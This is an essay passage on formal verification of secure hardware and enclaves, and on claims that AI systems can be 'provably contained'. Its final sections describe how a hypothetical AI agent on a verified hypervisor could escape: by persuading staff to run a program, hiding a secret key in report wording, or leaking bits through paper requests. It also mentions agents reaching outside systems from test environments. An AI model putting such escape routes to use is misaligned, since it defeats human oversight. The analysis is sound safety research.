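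Others have since turned this type of attack into a property that tools can check. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) presents a formal method for finding timing channels across a whole microcontroller, including its memory and devices. Its properties span as few as two clock cycles but cover attacks that last thousands, much as an induction step covers a run of any length. The method exposed a new variant of an attack through shared buses. The search is exhaustive only for the attacker that its users describe, so it would still miss attacks that depend on a capability they overlooked.

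A deductive error is a mistake in the reasoning that leads to the security claim. For example, researchers might prove a property of each protective circuit and then draw a conclusion about the whole device that doesn't follow. The deductive errors reported in 2022 must have been in VRASED, because nobody found a flaw in the reasoning about Sancus until 2024.

Van Bulck and Piessens had helped write the Sancus proof, so they knew it better than most attackers would. They and Bognar published patches where they could, but called them ad hoc and warned that the patches did not address the causes of the faults or rule out further vulnerabilities.

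### Repairing Sancus and its proof

Busi and colleagues used a tool called ALVIE to automatically check Sancus against its claimed security. The user describes what the attacker and the enclave may do, such as setting a timer for any of several moments or writing to a certain address. ALVIE runs these actions on a simulation of the actual circuit and builds a finite-state machine that can be used to predict what the attacker sees. It builds one for each value of the secret, with and without interrupts, and then checks whether the theorem's "if … then" statement holds for these machines.

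ALVIE rediscovered six of the seven mismatches in the original circuit. It missed the one about multiple enclaves because it could not yet create a second enclave. It also confirmed that the patches for those six worked and that later changes had not brought the faults back.

ALVIE found two new attacks in the fully patched version. The patched circuit forbids an enclave to access unprotected memory and resets the processor if it tries. Suppose an enclave branches on a secret, and one branch attempts the access immediately while the other waits a cycle first. An attacker can schedule an interrupt between the two attempts. The attacker's handler then runs only if the enclave took the slower branch, because otherwise the processor resets first. An enclave that resets the processor on purpose reveals its secret in the same way.

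In the Sancus model, a forbidden access raises an exception that the attacker can see and handle. Busi, Focardi and Luccio argued that making the circuit do the same would restore the theorem. Later in 2024, Busi, Degano and colleagues, in *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, showed that it would not, because the theorem was false even for the model. Their counterexample is an enclave that branches on a secret:

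- If the secret is not zero, the enclave waits two cycles and then attempts a forbidden write that takes four.
- If the secret is zero, it immediately attempts a forbidden write that takes six.

The exception comes after six cycles in both cases, so an attacker without interrupts can't tell them apart. But an attacker with interrupts can set one for just after the branch. If the secret is not zero, the first waiting cycle ends and the interrupt handler runs. If it is zero, the processor finishes the forbidden write, and the exception takes priority over the interrupt. The attacker learns whether the secret is zero by seeing which handler runs. The researchers confirmed this on the circuit as well as in the model.

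The proposed repair makes the exception arrive a fixed six cycles after the forbidden instruction starts. In the example, the exception then comes after 2 + 6 = 8 cycles if the secret is not zero and after 6 if it is, so even an attacker without interrupts can now tell the two cases apart. The repair restores the theorem but does not protect this program's secret, because the theorem guarantees only that interrupts give an attacker no extra power. The programmer still has to avoid writing such an enclave.

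The circuit could use its existing padding to implement the repair. *Exceptions Prove the Rule* explains how the proof would have to change but does not include a machine-checked version, and it recommends using proof assistants for such proofs in future. Rocq or Isabelle would not have accepted a proof of the original theorem, because the theorem was false. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) has since provided machine-checked proofs about enclaves on a different design based on CHERI, covering an enclave, the program that uses it and arbitrary hostile code. These proofs are also about a model of a machine.

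### A repair that still leaked

The repair of VRASED had a simpler flaw. An extended version, VRASED+, checks the tag that authenticates each request. Its code compared the received tag with the correct one byte by byte and stopped at the first difference. Bognar and colleagues showed that an attacker could guess the tag one byte at a time by timing the comparison. The developers replaced the function with "secure_memcmp", which always compares the whole tag.

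Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck, in *Wait a Cycle* (2025), found that the new function leaks too. After the first differing byte, it continues its loop but skips the remaining comparisons, so it finishes sooner when the difference comes earlier. On the simulated processor, it took 60 cycles when the first byte was wrong, 76 when only the first byte was right and 95 when only the first two were right. It also takes longer if the guess for a byte is too low than if it is too high, so an attacker can halve the range of possible values with each guess. Finding a byte therefore takes about 8 guesses, and finding a 32-byte tag, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, takes about 256. Three later designs with formal security arguments use the same function.

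The cryptographic circuit in Sancus has a similar fault, because it compares tags 16 bits at a time and stops at the first difference. For a 64-bit tag, an attacker needs at most 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 guesses. Van Dijck and colleagues used the leak to make an enclave accept a forged message, although they could not choose its decrypted contents. They fixed the circuit with a one-bit register that records whether any part of the tag was wrong.

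### Comparing a formal model with real chips

ALVIE tests a simulation generated from the circuit's source code, so it can't detect differences introduced in manufacturing. It also can't test most commercial processors, because they don't come with source code. Conformance testing compares a formal model with the chip itself. A tester chooses an instruction, fills the registers and memory with known values, and runs the instruction on the chip. The tester then checks every register, flag and memory cell that could have changed against the model's prediction.

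Researchers at the University of Cambridge tested their formal model of the Arm instruction set against development boards. The check that connects seL4's C code to its binary relies on a model from this work, so the tests support one of the assumptions behind seL4's strongest proof.

Testers can't try every input, so they use random values along with values chosen to reach each case in the model, such as an addition that overflows. Tests of single instructions can miss faults that depend on what ran before, like the extra cycle after an interrupt in Sancus. Manuals leave some results undefined, so a model has to allow several outcomes, and testing it against one chip doesn't show what another will do.

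Timing models need separate tests. Van Bulck describes MicroProfiler, which generates every instruction of a small microcontroller, measures how each one behaves and passes the results to a compiler that balances secret-dependent branches. This is practical on the processor used in Sancus because it has no cache or pipeline. On a larger processor, an instruction's timing depends on much more of the machine's earlier activity, so measuring each instruction once isn't enough.

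ALVIE's developers calculated how far such tests justify confidence. To check a finite-state machine for the first time, ALVIE runs at least this many random sequences of actions:

**(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + ln 2)**

Here ε is the highest error rate they will accept in the machine, and δ is the chance of accepting a machine with a higher error rate. They set both to 0.01, which requires 530 sequences for the first check and more for later ones. The theorem involves four of these machines, and 0.99⁴ is about 0.96, so with probability at least 96%, the final verdict is at least 96% likely to be right.

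These figures apply to sequences drawn at random from the actions the user allowed. An attacker looks for the rare sequence that breaks the system, and may use an action the user left out.

### The HACMS helicopter trials

The best-known favourable evidence comes from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2012. Its engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. They used seL4 to separate the software into parts with limited authority, and wrote critical code in languages that rule out many memory errors.

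The red team of professional attackers DARPA hired had taken over the original vehicles without much difficulty. They then spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt quadcopter, with access to its full source code, and found no security flaw.

In 2015 the red team spent another six weeks attacking the Little Bird helicopter. DARPA first gave them control of the part of the system that ran the camera software. According to Kathleen Fisher, who founded the programme, they could not break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation. In February 2017 Little Bird flew a mission while under attack from its own camera software and from a virus on a USB stick used in maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

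The trial is strong evidence for the design, because the red team had more access than most real attackers would, had not built the defences, and had beaten the earlier versions. But the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from proofs, because the engineers changed the design, the languages and the kernel together. The camera software ran under Linux in a virtual machine, and in 2015 seL4's integrity proof did not cover any configuration with virtual machines. The kernel's good performance was therefore evidence more about its code and design than about that proof.

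Six weeks is also short compared with the life of an aircraft. The critical cache-maintenance flaw that seL4's developers fixed in July 2026 was already in the kernel during these trials. The red team may not have had the authority to trigger it, but its failure to break in did not mean that the kernel had no serious flaws. The attackers were also trying to interfere with the helicopter, so a timing leak of the kind found in Sancus would have counted as success only if it helped them do that. In *Mind the Gap*, any violation of a proved property counted.

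### Why known failures give no failure rate

The published cases can't establish how often verified systems fail under attack, because few such systems exist and researchers don't choose their targets at random. They prefer open-source systems that they can run and modify. Sancus has had at least four published analyses since 2022, several by people who helped build it or prove it secure, and each found something new. A closed commercial system without known faults may have had no such scrutiny.

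Publication bias also makes attacks on verified systems appear to succeed more often than they do, because researchers can easily publish a successful attack on a "provably secure" system but rarely write up months of failed attempts. The rate also depends on what counts as part of the system, such as the unverified connecting code where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs.

Favourable results are just as hard to generalise. If each attack has the same chance p of success and the attacks are independent, n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A single attack fails at least one time in twenty for any p up to 95%. For 30 attacks to all fail that often, p must be at most 9.5%, and for 300 it must be at most 1%. The handful of trials in HACMS were not independent, because they shared a kernel and a red team.

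To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need:

- A list of verified systems, drawn up before the attacks begin, from which they choose targets at random.
- A statement for each system of the property it should have and the attacker it should resist, so that "failure" has a fixed meaning.
- A record of every attempt, including the failed ones, with the testers' skill, access and working time.
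- Similar unverified systems for the same testers to attack under the same conditions.

If testers spent 300 working days on each of 20 verified systems and broke six of them, the rate would be one broken system per 1,000 days of work. Researchers could compare this with the rate for the unverified systems to see how much difference verification makes. They would have to allow for shared parts, since a fault in VRASED may affect every design that reuses it.

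Researchers could answer a narrower question sooner by planting known faults in copies of a verified system, some in the code and others in its assumptions, and measuring how many the proofs and the red team each catch. *HardFails* could similarly report what share of bugs its tools missed because it had a list of 31 to look for. Results from planted faults would depend on how closely those faults resembled real ones.

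## Judging a claim that an AI system is provably contained

Nobody knows how often verified systems fail, so anyone judging a claim that an AI system is "provably contained" has to examine that system's own theorem and assumptions. The idea of provable containment comes mainly from researchers who want to use mathematical proof to control AI systems that may become more capable than people.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

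*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The argument starts from the facts that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that people can easily check a proof even if they don't trust whoever wrote it.

The proposal has two main parts. One is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it satisfies a specification. The other is provably compliant hardware, which checks the proof and will not run a program without one. AI systems may write the program and the proof, but not the checker. A developer who wants an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" would put those requirements in the specification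 and run only versions that provably meet them.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the verified programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, which AI systems would then rewrite as ordinary code with proofs. The proofs therefore would not cover today's AI agents, which rely on a neural network to decide what to do.

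One argument for requiring proofs of safety relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, the argument goes, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and a powerful attacker may find it. This is right about a complete mathematical description of a computer, but not necessarily about the computer itself. If the axioms include "memory changes only when a program writes to it", a safety property may have a valid proof and an attacker may still break it with Rowhammer. Conversely, a missing proof may only mean that the axioms omit some fact about the hardware that keeps the system safe.

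*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model predicts how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The guarantee doesn't have to be a proof that failure is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to check. They consider level 8 enough for a strong guarantee, and a verifier at that level may only search part of the possible states, as long as it can calculate how much it has left uncovered. They also give a formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each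 step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least:

**(1 − ε)ⁿ**

With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this is only about 37%. One suggested remedy is to run the AI system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

Researchers have made the fastest progress on generating proofs. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported results for "vericoding", in which a person writes a specification and an AI system writes both the program and the proof. AI systems succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark's group was also verifying the messaging app Signal. By September 2026, AI agents had written most of the proofs for a substantial part of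 Microsoft's cryptographic library. All of these tasks have a formal specification, but nobody has written one for a property such as "never lies".

The hardware is much further behind. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro's list of unsolved problems included a framework for provably compliant hardware and formal models of tamper detection. No chip maker appears to have published a proof of that kind since.

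### Limits built into AI chips

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest some narrower goals that engineers might reach sooner. These include AI chips that work only in permitted places, stop working after a set time, or have a switch that lets someone slow them down or turn them off remotely. Such limits have short specifications that don't mention human behaviour. For a chip that expires, the specification could be:

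**If the chip runs a program at time t, then t is no later than the expiry date.**

A proof that a chip will stop working after a set time has to assume that its clock is accurate and that the owner cannot turn it back. A chip that works only in certain places needs a reliable way to determine its location. The owner has the chip in hand and may want to defeat the limit, and attacks on the memory bus have shown how much an owner can do with cheap equipment. Even a limit that works controls only where and for how long the chip runs, not what an AI system does on it.

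Some researchers have therefore proposed checking what AI chips do without relying on the chips themselves. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design in which the owner keeps records of the chips' activity and gives an inspector cryptographic commitments, which prevent the owner from changing the records later. The inspector can demand randomly chosen parts of the records, which the owner enters into a secure computer that reports only the facts both sides have agreed to disclose. The design depends on repeating computations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment.

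A related working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, requires guards and inspections. Inspectors have to make sure the monitoring devices are correctly installed and wired, but they don't need to examine the silicon in depth. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative advances in technology.

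Random checks can be effective against large violations. If an inspector examines 1% of the records and a violation affects 500 of them, the chance of missing it is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. But random checks detect a forbidden computation after it has happened, so they can help states enforce an agreement with each other but would not stop an AI system from breaking out of its computer.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

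In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of the proposals by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues. Omohundro answered in the discussion that followed.

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a precise symbolic description of most of the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers checked its landing software with a formal tool, which could rule out certain software faults but not a broken transistor or a bad landing. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk to a Mars mission. Predicting the harm an AI system might do would be much harder. He argues that to know how a new virus affects people, researchers would have to simulate years of activity in a human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

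Omohundro replied that he was not proposing such predictions. A machine that makes DNA could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that had judged it safe, and the proof would cover only the machine's check of the signature. This narrower proof is more feasible, but it would not show that the approved sequences are harmless, because that judgment is left to the authority. He added that engineers already build reliable bridges using models whose limits they understand. That comparison is less convincing, because bridge design rules are meant for designers who want the bridge to stand. A hostile AI system could look for a design that follows every rule and still collapses.

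Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Omohundro thinks that known physics is accurate enough for everything except extreme conditions, such as those near a black hole. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification could require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. These answers deal reasonably well with undiscovered physics, but in practice nobody can calculate the behaviour of a whole server from the laws of particle physics, so verifiers have to use simpler models that leave things out.

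Dickson also pointed out that even perfect laws of physics predict nothing without data about the starting state. A multi-year Google project had mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone cannot supply. They would infer such facts from observations and allow cautiously for uncertainty.

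Omohundro's answer, given elsewhere in the discussion, is that a proof may need only a limit on what a system can do and not a simulation of it. He used the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and speed v, the spring has stiffness k, and x is the distance from the resting position, the energy is:

**E = ½mv² + ½kx²**

A weight on a frictionless spring has constant energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where m is its mass, v is its speed, k is the spring's stiffness and x is the weight's displacement from equilibrium. Since ½mv² is never negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). An upper limit on E therefore limits how far the weight can move from equilibrium, even if its starting position is unknown. The constant energy plays the same role as an invariant in a proof about a program. This approach suits systems designed to have such limits, including a hypervisor that confines a program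 to its own memory. No comparable limit is known for what a large neural network will write, or for how people will react to it.

A proof about one machine also doesn't show that the buyer has the same machine. Dickson concluded that buyers would need intensive, continuous inspections. Someone using an AI system over the internet would have no way to tell whether the proof they had received described the system answering them, which would leave them worse off than the buyer. Omohundro replied that hardware could erase its keys when it detects tampering, and that reliable records could document how each component was made and maintained. For Rowhammer, he suggested a formal model of the memory chip's physics, which AI systems could use to rewrite programs so that the programs never produce the dangerous access patterns.

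Attestation already provides part of what Omohundro describes, but researchers have repeatedly extracted the keys it depends on. His full answer requires hardware that nobody has yet built and verified, so Dickson's objection still holds.

Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models and specifications. Progress since 2024 fits this, as AI agents have taken over much of the proving but not the review of specifications.

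### Three meanings of "contained"

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "contained" for three different claims.

| Claim | Example for an AI agent | What a proof has to describe | Does a proof about the trusted computing base cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the computer | The agent's software affects other systems only through listed channels | The hypervisor, the hardware and the devices | Yes, if the proof's assumptions hold |
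| Safe behaviour of the model | The agent never writes a program with a certain kind of security flaw | The neural network, or a check on each output | No |
| No harm in the world | Nobody suffers harm because of what the agent writes | The people and systems that the outputs affect | No |

Tegmark and Omohundro combine three kinds of claim in one phrase. "Never escapes" is mostly about isolation, "never lies" is about behaviour, and "never invents bioweapons" depends on what an invention would do to people. In the later discussion, Omohundro described his aim as securing infrastructure against attacks by AI systems, which is closer to isolation.

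These claims are largely independent. A perfectly isolated agent can still write dangerous instructions, and a well-behaved agent can run on a computer with no isolation. Preventing harm also requires more than controlling outputs. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, a verifier without a world model can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause.

Developers can restrict a neural network's outputs without verifying the network itself. In the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier must approve an output before it can affect the world. This can work when the output has a formal specification. If an AI system translates a program from C to Rust, for example, the verifier can require a proof that both versions do the same thing. Advice in English has no such specification, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. A simple substitute,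 such as a list of forbidden words, may stop working once an AI system learns to satisfy it without doing what people wanted.

A proof about the trusted computing base can support a check on an AI system's behaviour, even though it doesn't establish that the behaviour is safe. The check is useful only if the system can't bypass or alter it, which isolation is meant to guarantee.

### An AI agent on a verified hypervisor

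Suppose a company uses an AI agent to survey research on battery materials. The agent runs in a virtual machine on a server with a formally verified hypervisor. The agent can communicate with the outside in two ways: it can write reports for the company's staff, and it can request papers from three online archives through a proxy, a program that forwards permitted requests and blocks all others. The company tells its customers that the agent is provably contained.

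The company wants to protect everything outside the agent's virtual machine, including its other computers and the rest of the internet. It also wants to keep the model's weights and a secret key from leaving the virtual machine. The attacker is the agent, which can't physically touch the server but can write to people who can. An assessor should assume that the agent has the same powers the games company had on the server it shared with the bank, and that it can keep trying for months. The result then doesn't depend on whether the agent is well behaved.

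The trusted computing base includes the same hypervisor, firmware and hardware as on that shared server, plus the proxy and its list of permitted requests. It also includes the staff who read the reports, because they could break the policy by acting on a request in a report. The main attraction of isolation is that the model stays outside the base, so nobody has to understand or verify its billions of weights.

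A suitable theorem states that the agent can affect anything outside its virtual machine only through two channels, its reports and its requests for papers. Formally, this is noninterference with an exception for permitted flows, where the observer sees everything outside the virtual machine and the permitted flows are the messages the agent sends through those channels. Two agents with different weights, keys or plans therefore have the same effect on the outside as long as they send the same permitted messages.

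**The assumptions and the evidence.** The theorem holds for the real server only under conditions such as these:

| Assumption | Evidence to ask for | Known difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The server runs a version and configuration that the proof covers | The verifiers' list of configurations, and a fresh run of all the proofs | seL4's proofs cover only one core |
| The binary behaves as the verified source code does | A check of the binary, or a verified compiler | The Nitro Isolation Engine's proofs assume a correct Rust compiler |
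| The firmware loaded that binary and left the machine in the right starting state | Boot measurements, and a review of the boot code | The proof of Amazon's first boot stage covers only memory safety |
| Devices can reach only the memory assigned to them | A proof or tests of the unit that checks them | An AI model usually needs an accelerator, which has direct memory access |
| The processor follows its instruction manual | The manufacturer's verification results | No published proof covers a complete server processor |
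| Memory changes only when something writes to it | Rowhammer tests on the installed memory | Error correction doesn't stop every attack |
| The agent cannot signal to other programs through timing | A separate machine, or a proof that includes timing | Most isolation proofs leave time out |
| The proxy forwards only permitted requests, and nobody changes its list without authority | A proof or tests of the proxy, and a record of changes | The proxy may run on an unverified system |

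The accelerator is a powerful device that constantly handles the agent's data, and its firmware is usually proprietary. seL4's proofs do not cover the unit that would restrict the accelerator, and the Nitro proofs do not yet cover the management of such devices. A company could therefore use a hypervisor with a sound proof and still have no proof for the accelerator, which runs most of the model's calculations.

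A red team's attack on this exact configuration would be the best additional evidence. Results from other environments are less useful. In 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had reached other organisations' systems from test environments. Neither company appears to have claimed that those environments were formally verified, so the incidents are evidence against ordinary test environments but not against verified isolation.

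### What the permitted outputs can do

The theorem applies only to pairs of runs in which the agent sends the same messages. Suppose the agent's report ends "The results look sound" in one run and "Please run the attached program as an administrator" in another. Because the messages differ, the theorem doesn't limit how else the runs can differ. If a staff member runs the program, it may do what the hypervisor stopped the agent from doing, and the theorem is still true. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect that an AGI could probably manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail.

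The reports can also carry secrets. A 2,000-character report stored at 8 bits per character takes up 16,000 bits, while a typical encryption key has 256. The agent could hide a key in its choice of words, and the staff might not notice.

A proxy that provably forwards only permitted requests has similar limits. If the agent can choose among 1,024 papers, each request conveys 10 bits, so 26 requests are enough to send the key to someone who can see an archive's log. A permitted request could also trigger a fault in an archive's software. To rule that out, the verifiers would have to describe the software on all three archives' servers, including faults that nobody has found yet.

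The company can reduce these risks by restricting what the AI system is allowed to do. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the system interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. If the only output is the checker's verdict on whether a proof is valid, people receive one bit of information per question, and a verdict of "valid" is reliable whatever the system's goals. The system could still withhold a proof it had found, but it could not send anyone a request. If people also read the proofs, they are again reading text that the system wrote.

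Such a system would be no use for surveying battery research. The company needs reports in ordinary language, so it must control their effects in other ways. For example, it could forbid staff from running anything in a report, or have someone without administrator rights read the reports first. The isolation theorem supports these measures by showing that there are only two channels to watch.

### Eight assumptions at 98%

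Suppose an assessor is 98% confident in each of the eight assumptions and treats them as independent. The probability that all of them hold is:

**0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85**

There is then about a 15% chance that at least one is false. To be 99% confident that all eight are true, the assessor would need to be about 99.87% confident in each.

The eight assumptions are unlikely to be independent, since one careless administrator could invalidate several, but this has a limited effect on the calculation. If each assumption has a 2% chance of being false, the probability that all eight hold is between 84% and 98%, however they are related. It is 84% (1 − 8 × 0.02) if no two are ever false together, and 98% if they are always false together.

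An attacker causes a more serious problem, because the 98% may no longer mean what the assessor thinks. For example, the assumption that the binary matches the source code is either true or false for a given binary. If it is false, the fault may appear only for one rare input, which ordinary users might never encounter in years of use but an attacker would search for. The chance of a failure in ordinary use may be far below 15%, but it rises to the full 15% against an attacker who can find and exploit any false assumption.

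An attacker can make other assumptions false. Memory that never fails in normal use may still be vulnerable to Rowhammer. If the assessor based the 98% on records of normal operation, it doesn't apply to a server under attack. The same assessor also usually makes all eight estimates, so overconfidence would make all of them too high.

It is often more useful to estimate how much work it would take to break each assumption. If breaking them takes w₁ to w₈ days of skilled work, an attacker who knows which is weakest needs at most:

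**min(w₁, w₂, …, w₈)**

Suppose seven of the assumptions would each take a year to break, but an attacker could change the proxy's list in three days. The system then withstands three days of attack, or less if the attacker can combine several smaller weaknesses. Making the other seven twice as strong would not help, so the company should fix the proxy first.

The estimate should also include routes that break none of the eight assumptions. If the agent could, after a week of reports, persuade an employee to run a program, the company can claim at most a week, even with a perfect proxy.
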